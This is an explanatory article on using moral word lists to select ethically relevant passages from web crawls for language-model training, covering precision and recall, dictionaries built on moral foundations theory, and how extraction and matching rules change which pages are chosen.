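# Finding ethically relevant text in web crawls with word lists: precision, recall and systematic errors

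## What ethically relevant text is and why curators search for it with word lists

A lexicon, or word list, is a fixed set of words or word patterns used to find texts of a certain kind. People who prepare training data for language models sometimes use one to look for writing about ethics. A curator might have a few billion web pages and want the ones that discuss right and wrong, perhaps to give a model more of them. Nobody can read that many pages, and running a large language model on each one costs more than the curator has. String matching is affordable. A program checks every page for the words on the list, such as "fair", "harm", "autonomy", "deceive" and "justice", and keeps the pages with a match.

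### Where the pages come from

The usual source is a web crawl, a very large collection of pages that a program gathers from the web. The best-known public crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been crawling since 2008. Its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Many pages contain hardly any prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average release since 2019 has 2.74 billion captures, of which 1.59 billion yield at least 500 characters of main text.

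Filtered crawl text goes into many pretraining corpora, the bodies of text from which language models first learn, before any training on instructions or preferences. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens (words and word fragments) for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

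Common Crawl contains only part of the web, and that part is not representative of the whole, as its staff told Baack. The organisation scores each domain by how easily a reader could reach it through links from other domains, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. About half of each crawl consists of addresses that earlier crawls had fetched. The crawler works from the United States, so it may receive the English version of a site that has several language versions. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) reports that English is the main language of 45 per cent of documents in the releases it sampled, and that the language shares do not match how widely people use those languages.

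Site owners can also refuse the crawler. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked the domains in three crawls from the summer of 2026 against national registries. The crawls contained 13.4 per cent of registered German domains and 23.7 per cent of Slovak ones. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 2.75 per cent of the sites missing from Common Crawl blocked its crawler by name, compared with 0.35 per cent of the sites it had recorded.

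The missing pages may not be mostly junk. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) examined 5.65 million hosts from a 2024 crawl and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully Common Crawl had covered a host and how much of the host's text an automatic quality score rated highly. It also estimates that about 58 million high-quality pages went uncrawled. Common Crawl publishes counts of pages, hosts and languages, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that these describe the crawl and do not model what it samples from.

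Nobody can tell from such counts whether moral writing is over- or under-represented. It may be under-represented, because people argue about right and wrong on Facebook and the *New York Times* site, and Baack names both among the sites that block most or all of the crawler's visits. A word list cannot fix this, because it can only find text that the crawler fetched.

### Four meanings of "ethically relevant"

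Even with a good enough crawl, the curator has to decide what to look for, because "text about ethics" can mean at least four different things. The example sentences are invented.

- A text can name an ethical topic: "The course on medical ethics and patient autonomy meets on Tuesdays."
- It can make a moral judgement: "It was wrong of the landlord to keep their deposit."
- It can reason about what to do: "If I ring her now she loses a night's sleep, but if I wait she may not get to say goodbye, so I ought to ring."
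- It can depict a moral situation without naming it: "She saw that the boy had given her ten pounds too much change, and walked back to the shop."

Of the four sentences, only the course notice contains a word from the curator's list, and it is the only one in which nobody judges, weighs or does anything. The examples somewhat understate how well word lists work, since many people do write "unjust" when they mean it. But they show why curators have to define what they are looking for before they choose words. A workable definition of ethically relevant text is text that states, applies, disputes or depicts a judgement about right and wrong. This definition includes the sentences about the landlord, the phone call and the change, and excludes the course notice.

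Text often names a moral issue without judging it. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of about 3,000 morality-indicating words to retrieve short passages from German newspapers, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia discussions and other sources. They were looking for moralizations, meaning arguments that invoke a moral value to support a demand, which is a narrower category than ethically relevant text. The dictionary retrieved a passage reporting that researchers had collected data on child poverty, which did not count as a moralization. It also retrieved one that did, which complained that a mayor keeps silent on child poverty while championing prestige projects and called for politicians to be held accountable. In the training and development data, only 18 per cent of the retrieved passages were moralizations.

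With the same dictionary, the share in the test portion was 45 per cent. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to extra checking, because three experts reviewed the test passages that the first annotators had called neutral and reclassified some of them. So even with a written definition and trained linguists, the share of hits judged genuine changed a lot after a second review.

Many researchers do not state a definition. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing and found that 61 (66.3 per cent) never defined the terms they used. Some used "moral" and "ethics" interchangeably, and others used "morality" for what the rest called values. The definitions that did appear differed. Roy and colleagues called morality a set of principles for telling right from wrong. Dondera described moral values as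 abstract motivations that drive opinions and actions, which would include ambition and thrift. Rezapour and colleagues tried to capture morality in tweets by counting the words that matched an expanded moral dictionary, which in effect defines morality as whatever the dictionary matches.

Vida and colleagues also distinguish descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe is right, from normative ethics, which makes claims about what is right. "Most people in the town disapprove of tax evasion" is descriptive and "tax evasion is wrong" is normative. The two sentences share most of their vocabulary, so a word list alone will not separate them. A curator may have little use for survey reports when teaching a model moral argument, but needs them to teach it what people believe.

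### Precision, recall and base rate

Once ethical relevance is defined, a curator can count a word list's errors. The table applies the five words from the opening example to ten invented passages, using the definition above.

| Passage | Listed word | Ethically relevant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If we tell him today it will only harm him, and he can't act before Monday, so we should wait. | harm | yes | correct selection |
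| It isn't fair to dock her pay for a day she spent in hospital. | fair | yes | correct selection |
| The consultant asked the nurse to deceive the family, and she refused. | deceive | yes | correct selection |
| The county fair opens at noon on Friday. | fair | no | false positive |
| A late frost can harm young tomato plants. | harm | no | false positive |
| She read the name in the lost wallet and drove forty miles to return it. | none | yes | miss |
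| Bake for 25 minutes at 180 degrees. | none | no | correctly left out |
| The 8.15 to Leeds calls at all stations. | none | no | correctly left out |
| The jacket comes in navy and grey. | none | no | correctly left out |
| Hold the power button to restart. | none | no | correctly left out |

A false positive is a passage that the list selects but that is not of the kind sought. A miss, or false negative, is a passage of the kind sought that the list does not select. Precision is the share of selected passages that are of the kind sought, here three out of five, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of all passages of the kind sought that the list selects, here three out of four, or 75 per cent. The base rate is the share of passages in the whole collection that are of the kind sought, here four in ten. The base rate in real crawls is probably far lower, which reduces precision even when the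 list stays the same.

These figures depend on both the list and the target. If the curator wants only passages that reason about what to do, the sentence about Monday is the only correct selection, and the same list's precision falls to 20 per cent.

The survey by Vida and colleagues provides a small real example of a keyword search. They searched three databases for terms such as "ethics", "morality" and "deontology", skimmed the abstracts to remove obvious mistakes, and had 155 scholarly papers left after removing duplicates. On closer reading, 71 of these were irrelevant, so precision was 54 per cent even after the first screening. The references of the remaining 84 led to eight more relevant papers that the search had missed. Its recall was therefore at most 84 out of 92, since it may have missed others.

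Recall is generally harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing how much relevant text is among the unselected documents. Lawenda used a classifier to find websites that opt out of AI training, checked its precision directly, and found that 120 of 121 flagged sites were correct. A check of 100 unflagged sites that contained relevant words supported only a lower bound of 76 per cent for recall.

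### Collecting, removing and measuring

Whether misses or false positives do more harm depends on what the list is for. With an inclusion list, which collects matching passages or gives them extra weight, misses usually do more harm. A reviewer or a slower model can later discard false positives such as the county fair, but no later step looks at the pages the list missed. False positives do more harm if the selected pages go straight into the corpus, because each one takes the place of something the curator wanted. At a precision like the 18 per cent for the German passages, most of the "ethics" portion would be about other things.

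A blocklist removes passages that match its words. In ordinary cleaning, its worst error is the false positive, because good text disappears and people who use the corpus can't tell that it was ever there. Baack reports the complaint that the list of obscene words used to filter C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl, also removed harmless writing from LGBTQIA+ communities. Misses matter more when even a little leftover text defeats the purpose, as it would for someone training a comparison model on text without any moral argument, or for anyone trying to keep out instructions for violence. *SoftMatcha* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large corpora, notes that finding all the harmful text is difficult because the same thing can be phrased in so many ways.

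The third use is measuring how much of a kind of text a corpus holds. False positives and misses can offset each other here, so only the imbalance between them distorts the result. In the table, the list selects five passages when only four are relevant, so the measured share is 50 per cent instead of the true 40. Real imbalances can be much larger. Visokay and colleagues, who used trained detectors to measure AI-generated text, ran one on pages captured before 2022, when the web held almost no such text. It still flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. The researchers therefore estimated error rates for each kind of page and corrected for them.

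Changes in page length can also distort comparisons over time. In the same data, the share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1 per cent in 2019 to 54.3 per cent in 2026. A longer page is more likely to contain "fair" or "justice" whatever its subject, so a curator who counts matching pages could mistake an increase in page length for an increase in ethical content.

### The case for lists, and the case against

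Low cost is the plainest argument for word lists. Yelp's *Analyzing the Web For the Price of a Sandwich* (2015) describes a search for American phone numbers in the text of a whole Common Crawl release, about 4 terabytes compressed. The search used one regular expression (a compact pattern that a program matches against text) and took about an hour on 20 rented machines, for $10.60. A more robust phone-number parser had proved too slow. The text files for August 2026 come to 5.84 tebibytes compressed, so the task is still similar in scale. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, which is built on a language model with three billion parameters, processed about 30 texts a second. At that rate the August crawl would take more than two years, and using more machines to finish sooner would cost more.

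Word lists are also easy to inspect. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) prints its entire ethics pattern, about forty entries from "moral" to "conscience", which its researchers used to label descriptions of a model's internal parts. Readers can quickly see that the pattern includes "harm", "harmful" and "deceit" but misses "harmed" and "deceive", and that "values" and "safety" will also match a lot of text about accounting and plumbing. When a list selects a page, curators can point to the word that matched. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can remove it and rerun the search without labelled examples or retraining.

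A word list also selects the same pages every time someone runs it on the same files, on any machine and in any year. This repeatability helps researchers compare two crawls or check someone else's corpus. It is harder to guarantee with a commercial model that its owner may update or withdraw.

Vida and colleagues, however, criticise most of the approaches they surveyed for looking only at whether certain words are present and ignoring context, on which moral judgements always depend. A word like "fair" is a much less reliable clue than a phone number, and even the Yelp search for phone numbers made errors. It ran into sites that list every possible number, and among the matched businesses whose web address Yelp already knew, it found that same address for only 48 per cent.

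A list of forty words is easy to inspect, but readers can't tell from it which of two billion pages it will select. The study that printed its pattern also needed a separate list of 88 model neurons to be counted as non-ethical regardless of what the pattern matched. Saving compute is also a weaker reason to use word lists now. Baack counts trained classifiers among the usual ways of filtering Common Crawl, so some builders can run more than string matching on every page.

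Repeatability is the least secure of the three advantages because a word list repeats its mistakes too. It tends to find writers who use the vocabulary of ethics and miss those who tell a story about a lost wallet. If the errors were random, a curator could make up for low recall by searching more pages, but with the same list, a larger search produces more text with the same bias.

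## How moral and ethical word lists are made

Much of a word list's bias comes from how people made it. Curators can write their own list or borrow one of several moral dictionaries that psychologists and linguists have published for studying speeches, news and tweets. Those researchers mostly wanted to measure moral language in texts they already had, which is a different task from selecting pages from a crawl.

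Most of the English dictionaries are based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It sorts moral concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (or purity) and degradation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) explains that the theory describes what people treat as moral and makes no claim about what is right. Each foundation is linked to an old problem of survival. Care is linked to protecting children, for instance, and sanctity to avoiding disease, which is why the theory covers waste products and sick people.

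### Experts write the words

Jesse Graham and Haidt produced the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) by hand. They gathered words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and sorted them by foundation and as virtue or vice. For the care foundation, "safe" and "shield" were listed under virtue, and "kill" and "ravage" under vice. The GDELT Project, a database of world news that scores articles with the MFD, lists eleven categories, two for each foundation and one for morality in general.

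The Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) was first used to compare sermons from Unitarian and Baptist churches. A word is useful for that comparison if it appears more often in one set of sermons than in the other, even if it is a poor sign of moral content in any single sermon. A curator who keeps or drops individual pages needs words that reliably indicate moral content on a single page.

Published sizes of the first MFD differ. *MoralStrength* (Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri, 2019) reports 324 entries in the file on the theory's website, of which 158 are whole words and 166 are stems that match any word with the same beginning. The stem for "abuse", for example, also matches "abused" and "abusers". *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 325 entries, or 591 words once the stems are written out in full. The one-entry difference is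 trivial, but whether stems are written out affects every comparison with later lists. MFD 2.0, with 2,104 words, is about six and a half times as large as the first MFD if each stem counts as one entry, and about three and a half times as large if the stems are written out.

A handwritten list contains only the words its compilers thought of. Araque and colleagues complain that the MFD is short and includes words people rarely use, such as "homologous" and "apostasy".

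### A computer suggests more words

Newer lists usually start from a small set of handwritten words, the seeds, and add words that a program finds to be related to them. One common tool is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector). A program learns the numbers from the words that surround each word in a very large body of text, and words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

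similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Suppose "swindle" has the invented two-number vector (3, 4), "defraud" has (4, 3) and "drizzle" has (4, −3). The similarity of "swindle" and "defraud" is 24/25, or 0.96, and the similarity of "swindle" and "drizzle" is 0. Real vectors have a hundred numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Someone who starts with "swindle" would see "defraud" as a suggestion and could accept or reject it.

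Jeremy Frimer and colleagues built MFD 2.0 by writing prototypical words for each foundation, looking up their nearest neighbours in the word2vec embedding, and deciding by hand which to keep. According to the documentation for one software version, *data_dictionary_MFD* in quanteda.dictionaries, the authors recommend MFD 2.0 over the first MFD. Provalis Research, which distributes another version, reports that the new dictionaries had higher average validity than the old ones, although its main reference is an unpublished manuscript.

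Checking the list by hand did not make it neutral. Nguyen and colleagues note that MFD 2.0 puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care. When they used the list to score 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts, posts that mentioned a mother scored much higher on care than posts that mentioned a father. With their own trained classifier, they found no significant difference between the two groups. MFD 2.0 also has "wife" and "group" under loyalty, and "organic" and "pandemic" under sanctity. Each of these is defensible as a word that people associate with a foundation, but is a very weak sign that a web page discusses right and wrong.

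Becker and colleagues built DIMI, the dictionary they used to retrieve the German passages on child poverty and many other subjects, differently. They took 130 seeds, including the German words for freedom, fairness and guilt, from earlier linguistic research on moralizing speech. They expanded these with co-occurrence profiles, which record the words that tend to appear near a given word, and cleaned the result by hand to reach 3,000 entries. They then used machine translation to put the entries into English, French and Italian, and people checked the translations.

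Words that often appear near a given word can be a looser guide to its meaning than its synonyms are. A search for words that appear near "guilt" might find "verdict" or "confess", which are often about guilt, but also words that merely occur in the same news stories. DIMI deliberately includes words that are moral only in certain contexts, and Becker and colleagues give "guise" as an example. DIMI's entries aren't labeled to show which words are openly moral, so a curator who wants only those has to sort all 3,000 again. This breadth probably helps explain why most of the passages DIMI retrieved were not moralizations.

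Araque and colleagues expanded the first MFD into MoralStrength using a third source of related words, WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They searched it for words that began with each MFD stem, so "traitor" also brought in "traitorous" and "traitorously". The search also returned unrelated words, such as "caster sugar" for the stem of "caste" and "Churchill" for the stem of "church", which had to be removed by hand. After this cleaning, the list had 1,148 entries.

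They then asked at least five crowd workers per word whether the word was relevant to its foundation and where it fell on a nine-point scale, for example from care to harm. This lets a user set a threshold and ignore words that people rated as neutral. They checked the quality of the answers only indirectly. Four of every 20 words were test items, and workers who failed more than one were excluded, but the test was about how pleasant the words were, because no earlier ratings of moral strength existed.

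How much a list grows depends heavily on the expansion rule. *From Stance to Concern* (2022) started from a lexicon by Araque and colleagues that had grown from about 480 terms to more than 2,800, and tried further ways of adding WordNet entries with similar meanings. One rule used only the meanings of a word for which WordNet lists that exact word first, and it added 995 terms. Dropping this condition added 5,623. A curator who reads only that a team "expanded the dictionary using WordNet" can't tell which rule it used.

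Expansion can also change which moral foundation a word is assigned to. *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (2016) describes a 500-word version of the MFD that reflects everyday usage on Twitter. "Insurgent" moved from authority to care in this version, and the stem for "terrorist", which the first MFD lists under loyalty, also appeared under care. New entries included "isis", "nazis" and "elitists". These show what people on Twitter were condemning at the time, but they would select a lot of ordinary history and news from a crawl.

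### Crowd workers highlight passages

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) takes its words from annotated text instead of seeds. Its makers gave 854 crowd workers news articles to read. Each worker had one foundation to look for and highlighted the parts of each article that seemed to reflect it. A word's weight for a foundation is then

weight = times highlighted / times seen

where both counts include only workers who were looking for that foundation. The word "suffer" has a care weight of 0.32, because workers looking for care highlighted it 32 per cent of the times they saw it. Every word gets five such weights, one per foundation, so nobody has to decide that it belongs to a single one. The finished list has 3,270 words.

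This method is appealing because hundreds of ordinary readers decide what counts as moral, and they see the words in context. But a highlight covers a whole passage and raises the weight of every word in it. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues print, ordered by weight, "pocket" comes right after "tortured" among the words for care, and "income" and "drivers" follow shortly. The makers kept any word that was in at least five highlights for some foundation and that workers had seen at least ten times for each foundation, so some weights are based on very little evidence.

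The choice of articles also affected the list. They date from November 2016 to January 2017, and "swamp" and "rigged" are among the strongest words for sanctity, probably because of Donald Trump's campaign slogans. The makers also excluded articles that contained no word from the first MFD, to give the workers more moral content to find. This was a sensible way to save the workers' time, but it meant they never saw an article that the older list had missed entirely, so the new method inherited some of that list's omissions.

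The eMFD also has a shorter version of 689 words, which leaves out words with neutral sentiment and lists each remaining word under its strongest foundation. It was meant to supply words for psychology experiments, where participants see a word without its context. A curator who matches single words on web pages might also prefer it to the full version, although its foundations still come from the same highlights.

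### How little the lists agree

These methods produce quite different lists, which suggests that they don't all find the vocabulary of morality. Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words common to the first MFD and MFD 2.0, or 47.5 per cent of the first MFD (in its written-out form) and 13.8 per cent of MFD 2.0. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5 per cent are in neither. The lists differ this much even though all three use the same five foundations and Graham and Haidt helped make both the first MFD and MFD 2.0.

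Some of the disagreement is superficial. The comparison treats different forms of a word as different words, and MFD 2.0 includes some forms but not others, such as "deify" but not "deified". Two lists can also share few words and still rank texts in a similar order, if each has enough frequently used words. The eMFD's makers tested something close to this by scoring 1,985 news articles with their own list and with MFD 2.0. The scores agreed fairly well for the vice side of care, where both lists have words about violence (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation was between about 0.25 and 0.45 for most other categories, and the scores hardly agreed at all for betrayal (0.16).

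A corpus description that says only "we used a moral dictionary" is incomplete, because using a different dictionary would produce a different set of pages. The lists themselves don't show which set is better.

### Where the five themes fit

The theory behind a list affects which words it contains. In MoralStrength, authority and sanctity account for 519 of the 996 listings under the five foundations, while fairness has the fewest, at 126. A curator who uses the whole list to find text on fairness, harm, autonomy, deception and justice would search mostly with words about obedience, tradition, purity and filth.

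Harm and fairness are the easy cases because each names one side of a foundation. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which uses MFD 2.0 to study how language models change people's writing, lists "harm", "threatens" and "injured" as examples of the vice side of care. It groups "justice" with "fairness" and "equality", so justice has no foundation of its own. Zangari and colleagues also list justice as a virtue of fairness. This grouping suits a complaint about unequal pay, but much writing about justice concerns punishment, courts or the limits of state power. A curator can't balance the two themes using a dictionary that puts both in one category.

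Deception is harder to place. In the theory it belongs under fairness, and Zangari and colleagues list it among the situations that originally triggered that foundation. The first MFD, however, has "deceive" under loyalty, although it has "honesty" under fairness. MFD 2.0 puts "mislead", "defraud" and "liar" under fairness but "infidelity" under loyalty. Either choice is defensible, because a lie can both cheat and betray someone. The category doesn't affect which pages match if a curator uses the entire dictionary, but a curator who uses only the fairness category from the first MFD will not be searching for "deceive".

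The original five foundations do not include autonomy. Haidt later proposed a sixth, liberty and oppression, which Zangari and colleagues describe as resentment of domination and a drive for autonomy, often in conflict with respect for authority. The first MFD predates this proposal, and MFD 2.0, the eMFD and MoralStrength did not add a category for liberty. Researchers who wanted one had to build it separately, without an agreed set of seed words.

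Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2022), in *LibertyMFD*, tried to get the seeds from data. They assumed that libertarians write about liberty more than other people, and compared articles from *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, with mainstream news stories from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the left, right and centre. For each word, they subtracted its share of all words in one collection from its share in the other. The words with the largest differences became seeds, some for liberty and some for everything else. They then scored every other word by adding up its embedding's similarities to the liberty seeds and subtracting its similarities to the other seeds.

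They also built a second list without seeds, by passing each document's label to its words. If a word makes up 2 per cent of a *Reason* article, its liberty score rises by 0.02, and the program adds up these amounts over all documents and rescales them. Both methods give odd results. The embedding method's top words for liberty include "distribution", "knowledge" and "expense", and the words it places furthest from liberty include "Georgia", "senator" and "Iowa". The label method puts "coercion" near the top, but alongside "corporations", "graduate" and "budgets".

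The likely reason is that the two collections differ in much more than their attitude to liberty. The *Reason* articles average 1,235 words and go back to 1968, whereas the AllSides items average 71 words and cover American news since 2013. A method based on any difference between the collections will therefore pick up the difference between magazine essays and election reports. Although both lists came from the same articles, the researchers' overlap score for them fell from 77.2 per cent to 39.5 per cent when it also accounted for whether the lists agreed on a word's direction.

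The lists also did poorly on 1,576 Facebook comments about vaccination, 178 of which annotators had marked as expressing liberty or oppression. The researchers used the F-score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over the comments with and without the theme. The embedding list scored 23.5 out of 100 and the other list 45.3, so they chose the latter as LibertyMFD. A program that answered "no" to every comment would have scored about 47. LibertyMFD did better as input to a trained classifier, but its advantage over using all common words as input was within the margin of error.

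Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*, acknowledge that the earlier work lacked solid human judgements to test against. They had nine crowd workers rate each of about 8,700 tweets on a scale from libertarian to oppressive, and built separate lists from the tweets, from Reddit forums, and from paired articles in Wikipedia and the conservative encyclopedia Conservapedia. They then merged the lists, averaging each word's scores and keeping only words that appeared in a set share of the lists. This should remove words that scored highly only because of one topic or website. But the material is still mostly political, and a curator's idea of autonomy also includes a patient who refuses surgery or a daughter who wants to choose her own husband, which people may describe in quite different words from those they use about political topics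 such as taxes.

Moral word lists can also be built on theories other than moral foundations. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, used the eMFD's annotation platform with a rival theory, which holds that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation. Their annotators looked for different things than the eMFD's did, so the same platform produced a different dictionary.

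### A 25-word example

A curator with five themes in mind can skip the theories and write a short list. The list below is an invented example, not a published lexicon. Its words are in their base form.

| Theme | Words | Place in the moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | fair, unfair, equal, impartial, discriminate | fairness |
| Harm | harm, hurt, suffer, cruel, abuse | care |
| Autonomy | autonomy, consent, coerce, freedom, liberty | none of the original five; later, liberty |
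| Deception | deceive, mislead, lie, dishonest, defraud | fairness in the theory; "deceive" under loyalty in the first MFD |
| Justice | justice, unjust, deserve, rights, punish | fairness |

At least nine of these words are also in the first MFD or MFD 2.0, so the list is fairly conventional. It mixes words that nearly always express a moral judgement, such as "unjust" and "cruel", with words that often don't, such as "equal", "lie" and "rights". Dropping the ambiguous words would make the list more precise, but it would also miss relevant text, because one of them, "fair", is probably the word people use most when they argue about fairness.

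The list has no words for loyalty, authority or sanctity. It would miss a passage saying that a son ought to visit his father in hospital, or one saying that tourists shouldn't picnic on graves. MFD 2.0 would catch the passage about the son, if only because "father" is one of its words.

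## How a word list selects passages from a crawl

A list of 25 words does not select anything until a program applies it, and the program's settings can change the result as much as the words do. Suppose a crawler has fetched this invented page from a village newsletter:

> Letters | Events | Contact us
>
> The care home told my aunt that the bus had stopped running, so that she would give up asking to go into town. It still runs twice a day. They deceived her, and she deserves an apology.
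>
> © 2026 Marsh Lane News. All rights reserved.

The letter accuses the care home of doing wrong, so a curator looking for ethically relevant text would want it. But if the program looks for the 25 words exactly as they appear in the list, it matches only "rights", in the copyright notice. It misses "deceived" and "deserves" in the letter because the list has "deceive" and "deserve". The program would select the page only because of the copyright notice, so if the curator removed the notice without changing anything else, the program would miss the letter.

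### From HTML to plain text

The crawler receives HTML, which mixes a page's main text with menus, hidden elements and styling. According to *FLUX* (2026), Common Crawl provides the HTML in WARC files and a plain-text version in WET files. Curators who start from the WARC files must choose their own extractor, a program that pulls the text out of the HTML.

Extractors differ in what they treat as boilerplate, meaning menus, notices and other text outside the page's main content. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three common extractors in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. JusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of links and its share of very common words such as "the". Trafilatura is also designed to keep lists, tables and comments, which matters here because readers often argue about right and wrong in comments. Resiliparse applies simpler rules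 and runs fast.

Li and colleagues put the same web pages through all three and then ran the same quality filter and duplicate removal on each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61 per cent survived in only one. A small part of this difference arose because duplicate removal could keep different copies of the same text in different versions. When the researchers combined the three versions and removed duplicates again, the total shrank by only 7 to 8 per cent.

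Models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard language tests, so a curator could not tell from the scores that the pages had changed. Scores do seem to differ, however, between models trained on extracted text and those trained on the ready-made WET text. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on WET text averaged 40.6 per cent, while those trained on text from the same three extractors averaged 44.0 to 44.7 per cent.

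The choice of extractor also changes the amount of text. From 10,000 WARC files, *FLUX* got 54.6 billion English tokens with resiliparse and 35.5 billion with trafilatura. A word list has more chances to match in the longer version, including in copyright notices. C4 and several other well-known corpora used WET files, where "rights" would probably select a great many pages because their footers contain "all rights reserved".

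### Passages and normalised words

After extraction, the program can treat the page as a whole or split it into passages. If one paragraph of a long gardening page complains about a dishonest neighbour, selecting the whole page brings in all the gardening as well. Selecting single sentences can leave out necessary context. "They deceived her, and she deserves an apology" is clearly a moral judgement, but without the surrounding sentences the reader can't tell what it is about. Windows of a fixed length, say 100 words, can also separate a judgement from the events it refers to. Overlapping windows mostly prevent this but select some sentences twice, so the program has to merge the overlapping selections afterwards.

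Next, the program normalises the text, which means removing differences that should not affect matching. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with 795 cybersecurity keywords, used on training prompts, not on a crawl. Before matching, the researchers removed web and email addresses and standardised spacing and special characters. They also ignored capitalisation.

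Ignoring case is usually sensible, since a list should find "Justice" at the start of a sentence, but it loses some information. "APT" is a security abbreviation for a persistent kind of attacker, but a program that ignores case will also find it in "an apt remark". The researchers stopped counting 17 keywords towards the decision, including "APT", "policy" and "secure", because they were too general. They also found that their English keywords missed prompts in other languages, so they used a language detector to leave those prompts out of the estimate.

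### Exact words, stems and patterns

To find "deceived", a curator can add every form of "deceive" to the list or have the program reduce each word on the page to its dictionary form, the lemma. When Nguyen and colleagues applied moral dictionaries to Reddit posts, their program looked up each word and then its lemma. On the newsletter page, this method finds both "deceive" and "deserve".

Stem entries, such as "venerat*" in the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, cover several forms of a word, but short stems can also match unrelated words. A curator who writes "harm*" to catch "harmed" and "harmless" also gets "harmony" and "harmonica". This has probably happened in practice, since the written-out version of the dictionary that Nguyen and colleagues used lists "harmonic" as a care word.

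Regular expressions give more control, and their most useful feature for a word list is the word boundary, written `\b`. It matches the position where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character, or the start or end of the text. Without boundaries, a search for "harm" finds "pharmacy" and "charming", "lie" finds "believe" and "client", and "fair" finds "affair".

Some curators deliberately match listed words even inside longer strings. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that removes adult sites by looking for words in their web addresses. The filter searches for unmistakable words inside longer strings because some sites disguise their names. That group leaves out "ass" because it would have blocked addresses containing "massachusetts". Other words count only when they stand alone, and milder ones such as "webcam" count only if the address contains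 at least two of them. The filter searches addresses instead of page text partly because earlier blocklists applied to page text had removed too much legal and medical writing.

### A published ethics pattern, tested by hand

The pattern in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* shows how much these details matter. It was written for descriptions of a model's parts, not web pages, so the gaps below would become errors only if a curator ran it on a crawl.

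One entry reads `harm(?:ful)?`, where the question mark makes "ful" optional. It misses "harmed" because the whole pattern ends with a word boundary, and in "harmed" another letter follows "harm". The table gives results for this and some other entries.

| Subject | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | harm, harmful | harms, harmed, harmless |
| Results of an act | consequence | consequences |
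| Deception | deceit | deceive, deceived, deception, dishonest |
| Fairness | fair, fairly, fairness, unfair | unfairly, unfairness |
| Justice | justice, injustice | just, unjust |
| Morality in general | moral, morality, ethical, ethics | morally, immoral, unethical |
| Guilt | guilt | guilty |
| Autonomy | nothing | autonomy, autonomous, consent, coerce |

The pattern contains mostly nouns, and many of the words it lacks are ones people use to accuse someone, such as "unjust", "immoral", "guilty" and "deceived". This may be because of how the researchers made it. They collected the words that occurred in the descriptions, had a language model mark the ones related to ethics, and drafted the pattern from those. They then looked for wrong matches, such as "justice" in "criminal justice system", and repeated the process several times. Descriptions of a model's parts tend to name topics, as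 in "harm prevention", so nouns were a reasonable choice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the unmatched descriptions for ethical ones.

A hyphen or apostrophe ends a word, so "duty-free" matches the entry "duty" and "harm's way" matches "harm". An underscore counts as part of a word, so "harm_reduction" in a file name does not match. The entry "categorical imperative" adds no matching texts, because "imperative" is also an entry.

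From the ten invented passages used earlier to explain precision and recall, the pattern selects the ones about waiting until Monday and docked pay, but also the ones about the county fair and the tomato plants. It misses the passage about the consultant who asked a nurse to deceive a family. On the newsletter page, it matches only the word "rights".

The same study labeled situations with a second list of 22 words, this time matching them without word boundaries. The researchers note that "rail" therefore matches "trailer". "Lever" would also match "clever".

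### Long pages match more often

Once the program has found the matches, it needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The simplest is to select any text with at least one match. This rule favours long texts, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let p be the chance that any one word is a match, and assume that the words are independent. The chance that a word is not a match is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n words is a match is (1 − p)^n. Therefore

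chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.002, or two matches per 1,000 words on average, a text of 100 words has an 18 per cent chance of selection and a text of 1,000 words has an 86 per cent chance. The chance passes one half at about 350 words. Both texts use the listed words at the same rate, so the longer one is no more about ethics. These percentages assume that matches are independent, but a writer who uses "unjust" once is likely to use it again, so the exact percentages for real text will differ.

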